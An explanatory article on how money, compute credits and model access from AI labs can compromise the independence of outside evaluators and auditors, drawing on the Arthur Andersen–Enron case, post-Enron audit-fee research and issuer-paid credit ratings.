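# Financial dependence on AI labs and the independence of their overseers

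## What it means for a checker to depend on the lab it checks

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their models can help a user write malicious software or work with dangerous pathogens, and they sometimes behave in ways that nobody intended. Governments, customers and the labs themselves therefore look to outsiders to test the models and inspect how the labs handle the risks. Many of these outsiders also receive money, free use of models, computing credits or privileged access from the labs, or hope to do business with them in the future. Other industries have had similar arrangements for decades. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and in some places factories pay the auditors who measure their pollution.

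A checker is any outside party in a position to find fault with a lab and to act on the fault or report it. There are five main kinds:

- An evaluator measures what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and can publish the results.
- An auditor compares a lab's safety claims and practices with a standard, and can refuse to give a favourable opinion.
- A red-team contractor tries to make a model fail or misbehave, and can report the flaws to the lab, or to the public if the contract allows it.
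- A cloud provider rents out the computers on which a lab trains and runs its models, and can cut off the computing.
- An insurer covers a lab or its customers against losses, and can refuse cover or charge more for it.

An evaluator or auditor has little power over a lab that can refuse to deal with it, and for now a lab usually can. Outside evaluation happens mostly when a lab invites or pays for it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits, but only from 2028. California's law of September 2026 lets evaluators earn an official designation but doesn't require developers to hire them.

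The specialist checkers are also small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the whole dedicated workforce, including government institutes, is probably a few hundred full-time people. It estimates that METR, one of the best-known nonprofit evaluators, had between 21 and 50 staff. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that a small organisation can easily come to rely on one of the companies it assesses.

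### Independence in fact and in appearance

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, a rule adopted in 2000, requires financial auditors to be independent in both fact and appearance. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor is objective and free of bias. Because nobody can observe an auditor's state of mind directly, the rule adds a test of appearance. An auditor fails this test if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor was incapable of impartial judgement. The agency kept both requirements when it later amended the rule, as the Federal Register's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) records.

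An auditor can be unbiased despite having ties that no reasonable investor would accept, or biased without having any visible ties. The SEC cared about appearance for its own sake because investors who doubt an auditor get little from even a sound audit. Likewise, an AI evaluator's favourable report is of little use if nobody believes it. But a checker's tie to a lab, however awkward it looks, is weak evidence that the checker got anything wrong, and showing that requires examining what the checker did.

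Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, turn the idea into practical questions about whether evaluators can choose what to test without a supplier's approval, publish freely, continue their work from one model release to the next, and test a system aggressively without risking their access. They applied these questions to twelve African evaluation projects and to joint exercises by ten members of an international network, mostly government institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding and model access behind them never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the definition, since control over resources is one of the criteria for independence, but it is still a reason to consider who supplies evaluators' computing and model access as well as who funds them.

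### Fees, in-kind support and financial stakes

The most familiar tie is fee dependence, the share of a checker's income that comes from one party it checks. Other professions set limits on this share, and Brundage and colleagues cite typical benchmarks of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Those limits would be hard to meet in AI for a firm that earned all its income from the labs it checked. Even if each lab paid an equal share, the firm would need at least seven labs to stay under 15%, and ten to come down to 10%. A large consultancy with thousands of other clients would not have this problem, at least by this measure.

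Contracts can forbid payment that depends on the result. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, forbids it and requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, follows principles that build on AEF-1. Banning such payment removes the crudest incentive, but the checker may still believe that next year's contract depends on this year's findings.

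In-kind support is help other than money, such as free model usage, computing credits, office space or privileged access. It may never appear as income, so a checker can have a fee dependence of zero and still rely heavily on a lab. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls for the funded period, but a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. Access is even harder to replace, because only the lab can open up a model it has not released, whereas an evaluator that loses a grant can look for another donor. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model. This pressure presumably grows with the level of access, and embedded evaluators have a lot of access to lose, since Anthropic and OpenAI promised in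 September 2026 to admit them on terms like an employee's.

A checker has a financial stake in a lab if it gains when the lab prospers, usually because it owns shares. With the other two ties, fees and access, the checker loses something only if the lab retaliates, but bad news lowers the value of shares no matter who publishes it or how the lab responds. Many of the people who know enough to audit a lab hold such shares, often because they have worked at one, and they may be unable to sell quickly while the lab is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the lab they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They fear that excluding every shareholder could leave too few qualified people.

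### DeAngelo's argument

The standard economic account of why a paying client has power over its auditor comes from two papers that the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo published in 1981. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out the steps. An auditor's costs fall once it knows a client's books, so firms competing for a new client offer to charge less than their costs in the first year, and the winner expects to recover the difference later. The later profits, which a checker expects from keeping a client and loses if the client leaves, are called quasi-rents. A client that can leave can therefore put pressure on its auditor.

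DeAngelo argued that the auditor's other clients weigh against this incentive. If an auditor hides a problem to please one client and the truth comes out, the others may leave too. The quasi-rents from those clients work like a bond that the auditor forfeits if caught cheating, and a large firm has more to lose than a small one. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981), the better-known of the two papers, therefore treats the size of an audit firm as a guide to the quality of its audits.

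A simplified version of the trade-off fits on one line. Suppose a checker has found something damaging. Leaving it out of the report pays when

d × V > e × L

where V is the expected future profit from the client, d is the added chance of losing the client after an adverse finding, e is the chance that the omission comes to light, and L is the checker's loss if it does. The left side is the expected cost of honesty and the right side the expected cost of suppression.

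Take some invented numbers. A contract yields $2m of profit a year for five years, so V is $10m if one ignores discounting. An adverse finding raises the chance of losing the contract by 0.3. An omission has a 0.05 chance of coming to light, and exposure would cost the checker $20m. Honesty then costs $3m on average and suppression $1m. If the contract yields only $0.4m a year, V falls to $2m, honesty costs $0.6m, and it becomes the cheaper course. The balance tips at about $0.67m a year. Changing one of the other terms can have the same effect:

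| Change to the invented example | Cost of honesty (d × V) | Cost of suppression (e × L) | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3m | $1m | Suppress |
| Profit of $0.4m a year (V = $2m) | $0.6m | $1m | Report |
| The lab cannot easily drop the checker (d = 0.05) | $0.5m | $1m | Report |
| Omissions come to light more often (e = 0.2) | $3m | $4m | Report |
| Exposure costs more (L = $80m) | $3m | $4m | Report |

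The same numbers show why the bond may be small in AI. Suppose that exposure would cost the checker half its future profit from every other client, and that each of those clients is also worth $10m. Each one then adds $5m to L, and honesty becomes more profitable only when the checker has at least thirteen other clients. A specialist in the most capable models would struggle to find thirteen labs that buy outside checks. The other clients also might not leave. A company drops a disgraced auditor because its investors no longer trust the auditor's signature. A lab looking for a lenient checker has no such reason to leave, and Kalkar and colleagues expect leniency to win repeat business where labs can shop around.

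### What the formula leaves out

When the theory was new, Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had yet shown that auditors' costs fall in the way DeAngelo assumed. They also found the link between the size of the bond and the auditor's chance of discovering a problem very vague.

Another difficulty is that V and L tend to rise together. An important client brings in more profit, but a botched audit of that client also does more damage in court and in the press. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested which effect is stronger in the local offices of the five largest accounting firms. Even a firm's largest client made up less than 0.2% of the total sales of the companies the firm audited, while the average client made up about 8% of its local office's total. Among 2,439 companies that were losing money or burning cash, those that made up more of their office's business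 were more likely to get a formal warning that they might not survive the year, the opposite of what fee dependence predicts. Francis sent the draft to the SEC while the agency was considering limits on auditors' consulting work, and signed the covering letter as KPMG Distinguished Research Professor. The finding may well be right, but KPMG was one of the five firms, and a test of apparent independence would take his title into account.

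The formula also treats the checker as a single person with one set of gains and losses. In its 2000 rule, the SEC cited studies suggesting that a partner who gives way to a client keeps much of the income, while the damage to reputation is spread across the whole firm. Honesty could therefore be in a firm's interest but not in the interest of some people who work there. L also covers only what the checker itself would lose, not harm to the public, and the law can reduce the checker's losses. The law professor John Coffee told the SEC that four legal changes since 1994 had made auditors much harder to sue, just as their consulting income from clients was growing.

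The inequality's largest omission is unintentional bias. It describes a checker who knows the truth and decides to hide it, but psychologists told the SEC that a stake in the outcome can skew the judgement of people who believe they are being fair. Raising e or L does little against this bias, because a checker who sees nothing to hide does not weigh the risk of exposure.

### Where dependence can act

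DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. The inequality covers only reporting. In practice, dependence can affect whether a checker accepts the work, how the scope is set, what the checker finds, and whether the finding is published.

Pressure on a checker can begin before any testing. A checker that hopes for more contracts is in a weak position to refuse a job that allows too little time or access, and the lab can pass over checkers known to be strict. Choosing a checker because it is likely to give a favourable verdict is called opinion shopping.

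Labs also have a large say in the scope of an assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, says developers decide when to engage outside assessors and how deeply. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks for an assessment and often had only days, and that most could do little beyond sending a model questions and reading its answers. An accurate report produced under these limits can still miss the main problem.

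Reaching a finding takes judgement, which can be biased. Brundage and colleagues observe that the criteria for whether a model "passes" are often unwritten, and different evaluators set the threshold for a dangerous capability at different levels. Evaluators also have to decide whether an odd result is a warning or a fluke, and how hard to keep probing a model that has not yet misbehaved.

Finally, the lab may control what a checker can publish. Most evaluations run under confidential contracts, which may give the lab a redaction right, the power to remove material from a report before it appears. Some labs' own reports refer to outside testers without naming them. Kalkar and colleagues note that disputes over publishing have already arisen around the embedded evaluators.

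Cloud providers and insurers seldom write reports, but they face the same four decisions. A cloud provider decides whether to take a lab as a customer, what to forbid in its terms of use, whether the lab has broken those terms, and whether to enforce them openly. An insurer decides whether to offer cover, which questions to ask and which losses to exclude, how risky the lab is, and whether to disclose a refusal.

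## Arthur Andersen, Enron and the research on audit fees

Companies have paid their own auditors for generations, so financial auditing offers the longest record of overseers who depend on the companies they oversee. Its best-known failure is Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen audited the energy trader Enron for sixteen years, until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron was based in Houston and had ranked seventh among American companies by reported revenue.

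### What Enron paid

Andersen earned about $52m from Enron in 2000, or $1m a week. A U.S. Senate subcommittee that investigated Enron's board found that about $25m of this was for auditing and about $27m for consulting. Consulting fees had first exceeded audit fees in 1999. Other official totals for 2000 range from $47.9m to $58m, presumably because they cover different periods or kinds of work. The *CCS ENRON Report* (2003), the final report by the bankruptcy court's examiner, Neal Batson, gives the lowest. *United States of America v. Arthur Andersen, LLP* (Higginbotham, 2004), an appeals court's opinion in the criminal case against the firm, gives the highest and adds that Andersen projected $100m for the following year.

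Andersen advised Enron on some of the transactions that it then had to audit. It billed $5.7m for advice on LJM and Chewco, two groups of partnerships that later became central to the scandal. It also did internal auditing for Enron, which called the combination an "integrated audit". Most of the directors whom the Senate staff interviewed saw this closeness as an advantage.

Enron's fees were a small share of Andersen's total revenue. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, said on television in January 2002 that the firm took in about $10bn a year and that Enron accounted for a fraction of 1% of its fees. He was right, and even the projected $100m from Enron would have been only 1%, far below the 10% or 15% at which other professions start to worry.

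Enron was, however, Andersen's largest client in the Gulf Coast region, according to the 2002 indictment in *United States of America v. Arthur Andersen, LLP*. More than 100 people worked on the account, many of them full-time in Enron's Houston building. They carried Enron identity cards and wore Enron golf shirts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen's Reputation in Shreds*. Batson counted at least 86 accountants who left Andersen for Enron between 1989 and 2000. Enron's chief accounting officer and treasurer had both come from Andersen.

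John Coffee blamed the growth of consulting. He told Multinational Monitor (2002) that an auditor would once have been irrational to risk its reputation for a client worth less than 1% of its revenue, but that clients had since begun to bring in much more income. This doesn't quite fit Enron, which was worth less than 1% of Andersen's revenue even with consulting included. The risk makes more sense for the Houston partners, who would have lost a large part of their business if Enron had left.

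### What Andersen's partners knew

Much of the disputed accounting involved special purpose entities, companies set up to hold particular assets or debts. Enron could keep such an entity off its balance sheet if an outside investor supplied at least 3% of the capital and that money was really at risk. In several cases the supposed outsider was LJM, run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. Four entities known as the Raptors were meant to protect Enron against falls in the value of its investments. A committee of Enron's board, chaired by William Powers, later concluded that Enron was in effect "hedging risk with itself", since the Raptors held little except Enron's own stock and claims on it.

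Andersen recognised much of the danger. Its annual client reviews for 1999 and 2000 placed Enron in the "maximum" risk category. In February 1999 David Duncan, the partner who led the Enron team, briefed the audit committee of Enron's board on practices he had rated as high risk. He began his handwritten notes with "Obviously, we are on board with all of these," then added that many of them pushed limits. According to the U.S. Senate subcommittee, Andersen did not recommend any change at that meeting and no director asked for one. The audit committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, later testified that he didn't remember hearing that the accounting pushed limits, and that Andersen usually said it was comfortable with the accounting.

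On 5 February 2001, fourteen senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. An email summarising the meeting mentions Fastow's conflict of interest, the amounts held off the balance sheet, and earnings that someone had called "intelligent gambling". The partners decided to keep Enron because they believed they had the right people and processes to manage the risk. Fox News (2015) reported that they also estimated Enron's fees could reach $100m a year. The email doesn't give the fees as the reason, and an auditor can have good reasons to keep a risky client, since leaving may only pass the problem to a less careful auditor. But the partners had an obvious financial interest in concluding that they could manage the risk.

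The partners had also seen a slide, intended for Enron's audit committee, stating that applying accounting rules to Enron's transactions often required "extreme" judgement. When Duncan's team presented the slide to the committee a week later, "extreme" had been replaced with "significant", though Batson notes that Duncan may still have said "extreme" aloud. The partners also had figures showing how much the transactions contributed to Enron's results, but the committee did not receive these figures.

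Andersen's accounting specialists, who were separate from the Enron team, gave the strictest advice. One of them, John Stewart, wrote in February 2000 that he thought an early version of the Raptor structure had no substance. A year later, Andersen's Chicago office told Duncan that Enron could not offset the losses of some Raptors against the gains of others, calling it a "black and white" violation. The Houston team let Enron do it anyway. Enron also asked Andersen to remove Carl Bass, a specialist who had objected to its accounting, from its work. Andersen agreed, although Bass continued to give some advice on Enron.

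This split inside the firm is some of the best evidence that dependence mattered in the Enron case. Andersen employees looked at the same transactions, and those whose work did not center on Enron were harder to satisfy. The comparison is imperfect because the specialists also knew the rules better and had the job of interpreting them.

Enron put the same kind of pressure on the bank Merrill Lynch. In 1998 it excluded Merrill from managing a $750m share offering because Enron's managers disliked the bank's analyst's reports on Enron. Merrill's chief executive intervened, and Enron let the bank back in. A month later Merrill fired the analyst and hired one with a better opinion of Enron. Merrill's revenue from Enron rose from $3m in 1998 to $40m in 1999.

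Dependence only partly explains Andersen's failure. Enron's officers hid side agreements that guaranteed outside investors their money back, and Andersen's accountants said they would never have approved the transactions if they had known. An auditor that didn't depend on Enron's fees could have missed these agreements too, although Batson thought a court might find that Andersen had overlooked obvious warnings.

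The directors who were supposed to supervise the auditor did little to offset the managers' influence. No member of the audit committee had ever telephoned Andersen. At the Senate hearing, Jaedicke agreed that he had never known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, and said that auditors who did so "would not last very long."

### The collapse of both companies

On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618m and a $1.2bn reduction in shareholders' equity. It filed for bankruptcy less than seven weeks later. Batson attributed virtually all of the $979m profit that Enron had reported for 2000 to six accounting techniques that Andersen had helped to implement and had approved.

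Andersen accepted only part of the blame. Its executive C.E. Andrews told senators that an error of judgement by the firm accounted for 20% of the restated earnings and had not caused Enron's collapse, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron's auditor admits accounting error* (2001). When the Powers committee criticised the firm's audits, Andrews dismissed its findings as a "self-review" that lacked independence, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). His objection had some merit, because Enron's board had set up the committee. But the Senate subcommittee and the bankruptcy examiner, which had no such tie to Enron, also criticised Andersen.

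Andersen's Houston staff shredded large quantities of Enron documents, stopping only when the SEC served a subpoena in November. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing the SEC in June 2002. The appeals court upheld the verdict in 2004, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned it in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions. By then Andersen had long stopped auditing public companies.

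Clients had begun to leave well before the verdict. Time named Merck, Freddie Mac and Delta among those cancelling contracts. DeAngelo thought the threat of losing clients would keep large auditors honest, but it had not kept Andersen honest, even though the penalty was about as severe as one can be.

One reason may be that Andersen's earlier failures had cost it little. In June 2001 it settled with the SEC over its audits of Waste Management, which had corrected its past earnings by more than $1.7bn, then the largest restatement in history. Andersen paid a $7m fine, a record for a large accounting firm but equal to only seven weeks of fees from Enron. It is also unclear how many clients would have left over bad audits alone, without the shredding and the indictment.

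### Do fees affect audits in general?

A single audit failure cannot show how often fees affect audits. Researchers could study this using data from the SEC's 2000 rule, which required companies to publish what they paid their auditors for auditing and for other services. The first figures came out in early 2001.

In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (2002), Frankel, Johnson and Nelson used the disclosures of roughly 3,000 companies and looked for two signs that managers had adjusted their profits. The first was earnings that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts, since a company about to fall a cent short has the most to gain from a small adjustment.

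The second sign was unusually large discretionary accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations bring in. A company with a profit of $10m and operating cash flow of $4m has accruals of $6m. Most accruals arise from ordinary business, such as sales that customers have yet to pay for. Researchers therefore estimate the normal accruals for a company with similar sales growth and equipment. If the estimate is $5m, they treat the remaining $1m as discretionary, meaning it may reflect the managers' choices.

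Companies that bought more non-audit services showed more of both signs, while those that paid higher audit fees showed less. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson, Nelson and Frankel (2002) also reported no link between non-audit services and whether companies met other earnings targets. Share prices tended to do worse on the day a company disclosed unexpectedly high non-audit fees. The researchers called this "modest evidence" that investors were worried, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*. The share prices are evidence about independence in appearance, because suspicious investors would have driven them down whether or not their suspicions were correct.

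Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, reworked the test on a sample of similar size. Frankel and colleagues had measured the size of discretionary accruals regardless of whether they raised or lowered profits, although an auditor favouring its client would normally allow accruals that raised them. Ashbaugh and colleagues separated accruals that raised profits from those that lowered them. They also adjusted for each company's performance, because unusually good or bad years produce unusual accruals without any manipulation. They found no systematic evidence that buying more non-audit services had compromised auditors, and no reliable link between those purchases and meeting analysts' forecasts.

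Other researchers studied an explicit decision by the auditor instead of accruals. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined which of 1,158 financially distressed companies received a going-concern opinion, the same formal warning that Reynolds and Francis had studied. Neither non-audit fees nor total fees made a warning less likely. The published version of Reynolds and Francis's paper (2001) also found that the clients that mattered most to a local office reported more conservative accruals.

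Reputation and the threat of lawsuits could explain both results. When a company fails without a warning from its auditor, the omission is public, and investors who lost money have a reason to sue, especially if the client was large. A failing company also has few years of fees left to pay. Even an unscrupulous auditor might therefore issue the warning.

The evidence from going-concern opinions is strongest where mistakes are easy to see and the client has little future business to offer, so it may not extend to cases like Enron. Enron was reporting record profits in 2000 and would not have appeared in a sample of distressed companies. Its auditor had to decide how to account for complicated transactions that few outsiders would ever examine, and the fees from Enron were expected to double.

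### Why cause is hard to establish

Companies and auditors choose each other and agree on fees, so differences between high-fee and low-fee clients can have many causes. A fast-growing company with complicated finances may need more consulting and also have unusual accruals. Managers who like aggressive accounting may prefer an auditor that sells them other services, in which case the managers' character explains both the consulting fees and the accounting. High audit fees may mean that the client is valuable to the auditor, or that the auditor found it risky and did more work.

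Consulting may even improve an audit, because the auditor learns how the client's business works. If it helps some audits and corrupts others, a study of the average effect could find nothing. Accruals are also such a rough measure that a study could easily miss a modest effect. The early null results are therefore good evidence that auditors don't routinely sell their opinions, but much weaker evidence that fees never matter.

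Most of these studies also used the fees a client had already paid, whereas an auditor's incentive comes from what it might earn in future. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, looked instead at what clients bought later. They found signs of lower audit quality at clients that went on to buy more non-audit services, but this pattern faded after the reforms of 2002. Later purchases are an imperfect proxy for what auditors expected at the time, which nobody can observe, but the study comes closer than the earlier ones to testing the incentive in DeAngelo's model.

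A more recent study suggests that consulting can lower audit quality without compromising auditors' independence. Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer (2021), in *The distraction effect of non-audit services on audit quality*, compared local offices of audit firms and found lower audit quality at those that focused more on selling other services to their audit clients. They attribute this to distraction. Partners who spend their time and best staff on consulting have less of both left for audits, including the audits of clients that buy nothing else, so limiting each client's purchases would not necessarily solve the problem.

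### Bias that auditors do not notice

Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, argued that most bad audits come from honest people whose judgement leans towards the client without their noticing, and that the debate after Enron had focused too much on corruption. Accounting rules leave a lot open to interpretation, and people who would benefit from one reading tend to find it more convincing. Auditors also only have to accept the client's figures, which is easier than producing biased figures themselves. They know the client, while the investors who might suffer are strangers, and the harm to them is uncertain and far off. Small concessions then build up, until correcting them would mean admitting to earlier mistakes.

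In one exercise, 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company was their client were about 30% more likely to approve its accounting, even though no fee or future contract depended on their answer.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, tested whether people believe their own biased judgements. Participants all read the same information about a company for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one side. The auditors' public valuations favoured their clients. The experimenters then asked for private estimates and rewarded accuracy, which gave participants who had deliberately skewed their public valuations a reason to correct them. Their private estimates stayed biased in the same direction, which suggests that they believed what they had said.

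Another possible explanation is that people who have just defended a number stay close to it out of habit, even without a client. The experiment also left out much of what restrains a real auditor, including professional standards, review by colleagues and the risk of losing a licence. It shows that a weak tie can bias a sincere judgement, but not how large the bias is in an actual audit.

The Enron records contain signs of both kinds of failure. When Duncan noted that he was "on board" with practices to which others might object, he could easily have persuaded himself that they were acceptable. Whoever replaced "extreme" with "significant" on a slide probably knew they were softening the wording.

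### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

By July 2002 the House and the Senate each had a bill to reform auditing. The Congressional Research Service (2002), comparing them, singled out the question of whether Andersen's extensive consulting had compromised its independence. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the same month. Together with the SEC's rules, it changed the relationship between auditors and listed companies in several ways:

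- An auditor may not sell an audit client certain services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems, valuations, internal auditing and management work. It may still give tax advice and provide other permitted services if the client's audit committee approves them in advance.
- The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave the account after five years and stay away for another five.
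- A company may not use an audit firm if its chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year.
- An audit committee made up of independent directors appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work.
- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its money comes mainly from a compulsory levy on listed companies.

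Some of these reforms would not have made a difference at Enron. The ban on internal auditing would have ended the "integrated audit". But Duncan led the Enron team for five years, from 1997 through 2001, which the rotation rule would have allowed. Enron already had an audit committee whose charter required it to ensure the auditor's independence, yet the committee relied on what managers and Andersen told it. A committee with the power to hire and fire the auditor is better placed to protect the auditor from managers if it wants to.

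### What the reforms achieved

Non-audit fees fell sharply as a share of what listed companies paid their auditors. It is harder to show that audits improved, because much else happened at the same time, including changes to the rules on internal controls and the disappearance of Andersen.

Inspection has some of the best evidence behind it. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, even those with clients listed in the United States, which gave researchers a comparison group. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that auditors subject to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in internal controls, and that their clients showed fewer signs of managing earnings. The countries that refused access differ in other ways, but the result suggests that auditors behave differently when they know someone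 may check their work.

In 2023 PCAOB inspectors still judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in about 46% of the audits examined. The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. PCAOB staff, some of whom wanted jobs at KPMG, also leaked lists of planned inspections to the firm. In 2019 KPMG paid $50m to settle SEC charges that included its use of those lists.

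The evidence for partner rotation is mixed. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied the corrections that auditors in China demanded before companies published their accounts. Auditors demanded more corrections in a partner's final year and in the successor's first year. Departing partners may have been more careful because they knew a successor would soon review their work. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used PCAOB data on American audits and found little sign that quality improved under a new partner or declined the longer a partner stayed. In both countries, the new partner works for the same firm, which still wants to keep the client.

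### The 15% threshold

The American reforms restrict what auditors sell and who appoints them. The international code of ethics for accountants also limits how much of a firm's income may come from one client. For a listed company or another client of public importance, the threshold is 15% of the audit firm's total fees, counting fees for all services. If the client's fees exceed it for two years in a row, an accountant from outside the firm must review the second year's audit before the firm issues its opinion. The firm must also ensure that its dependence is made public. After five consecutive years above 15%, it must resign unless there is a compelling public-interest reason for it to stay and a regulator or professional body agrees. For other clients, the threshold is 30% over five years, and exceeding it requires an outside review but not resignation.

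The current version applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2022. A firm that counts from then will not complete five years until it has audited the accounts for 2027, so there is no record yet of the resignation rule's effects. The time limit lets a small firm take on a large client and gives it several years to find others. However, the rule measures income across the whole firm. Andersen could have earned twenty times as much from Enron as it did in 2000 and still stayed below 15%, even if its partners in Houston depended heavily on the account.

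Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had proposed going much further, with companies hiring auditors for a fixed term at a fixed fee and unable to dismiss them early or rehire them afterwards. The company would still pay, but the auditor would have no future contract to protect. The European Union adopted part of this idea in 2014 by requiring listed companies to change audit firms periodically, usually after ten years, with extensions possible. In the United States, the PCAOB raised the idea of compulsory rotation in 2011. Audit firms and their clients objected to the cost and the loss of experience, the House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the PCAOB dropped it. American companies still pay their auditors and can keep the same firm indefinitely.

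## Credit rating agencies paid by the issuers they rate

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks that sold complex bonds could show a planned bond to several credit rating agencies, find out how each would probably rate it, and pay only for the ratings they decided to use. A listed company, by contrast, has one auditor at a time and must publish that auditor's opinion, favourable or not.

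A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. S&P and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA, the safest grade, through AA, A and BBB to BB and below, and Moody's has close equivalents. Bonds rated BBB- or higher count as investment grade. A better rating usually lets the seller of a bond, known as the issuer, pay less interest. It can also attract more buyers, because some pension funds and other institutions are allowed to buy only bonds above a certain grade.

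### The move to issuer-pays

John Moody sold the first ratings to investors in a printed volume in 1909. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that ratings affected bond yields even though no regulation required anyone to use them. Investors paid for ratings until Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. The agencies had lost some income under the old arrangement because investors could get the ratings from others who had bought the books (Financial History, 2015).

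Regulation soon made the agencies harder to avoid. In 1975 the SEC tied brokers' capital requirements to the ratings of the bonds they held, and it accepted ratings only from agencies it recognised. By 2000, mergers had left just three of these: Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

The conflict of interest grew with structured finance, in which a bank pools many loans and sells claims on the payments. One such product, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), is often built from mortgage-backed bonds. The bank divides the CDO into layers called tranches. If a $100m pool has a senior tranche of $70m, the other tranches absorb the first $30m of losses, so the senior tranche may earn an AAA rating even though the loans are risky. The larger the share that an agency will rate AAA, the more of the CDO the bank can sell at a low interest rate.

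Banks could adjust a CDO until it earned the ratings they wanted. They had free access to the agencies' software and often knew the probable result before asking for a rating. A bank then sent its plans to one or more agencies and discussed the assumptions with their analysts. If the bank and an agency could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and go to another agency, and investors would not hear about the disagreement.

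Eric Kolchinsky, who had run a CDO team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse only one questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and got the AAA ratings he wanted. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) quote this testimony in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*. They also quote Gary Witt, another former Moody's manager, who said that banks threatened to drop an agency to get their way in disputes.

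The threat was serious because few banks arranged these deals. In a sample that the SEC examined, 12 banks arranged 80% of the bonds backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit), and 11 arranged 92% of the CDOs built from such bonds. A rating agency that offended a few large banks could have lost much of its most profitable business, whereas Andersen had earned only a tiny part of its revenue from Enron.

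### How honest ratings become inflated

Opinion shopping can inflate published ratings even if every agency gives its honest view. Suppose a bond deserves an A. Three agencies rate it independently, and each is equally likely to choose BBB, A or AA. Each agency is right on average, but the issuer sees all three ratings and publishes only the highest.

There are 27 equally likely combinations. In 19 of them, at least one agency chooses AA, so the issuer publishes an AA, which is one grade too high. In seven, the best rating is an A, which is correct. In the remaining one, all three agencies choose BBB, so the published rating is one grade too low. On average, the published rating is two-thirds of a grade too high.

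The bias grows if the issuer consults more agencies or if the agencies make larger errors:

| Agencies the issuer consults | Average inflation if errors are one grade | Average inflation if errors are two grades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 grades | 0.89 grades |
| 3 | 0.67 grades | 1.33 grades |

Skreta and Veldkamp used this effect in 2009 to explain why the issuer-pays model seemed to work for so long. Issuers had been paying since the 1970s, yet until shortly before the crisis agencies had upgraded bonds more often than they had downgraded them. The two economists argued that this changed because the products became more complex. Agencies tend to agree about a simple bond, so the issuer has little to choose from. They disagree more about a complicated one, so the best rating is further above the average.

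Investors who understood that issuers shop for ratings could mark down the published rating, but the right markdown depends on how many agencies the issuer consulted, which investors did not know. Griffin and colleagues describe a model by Sangiorgi and Spatt in which shopping does no harm if issuers must disclose every agency they approached.

### When reputation stops working

The agencies have long answered, much as DeAngelo did for large audit firms, that no single fee is worth the risk to their reputation.

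Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested the argument in a mathematical model. In the model, reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough part of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency will be too lenient, and if its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings. An agency may therefore earn trust with accurate ratings and later use that trust to sell inflated ones.

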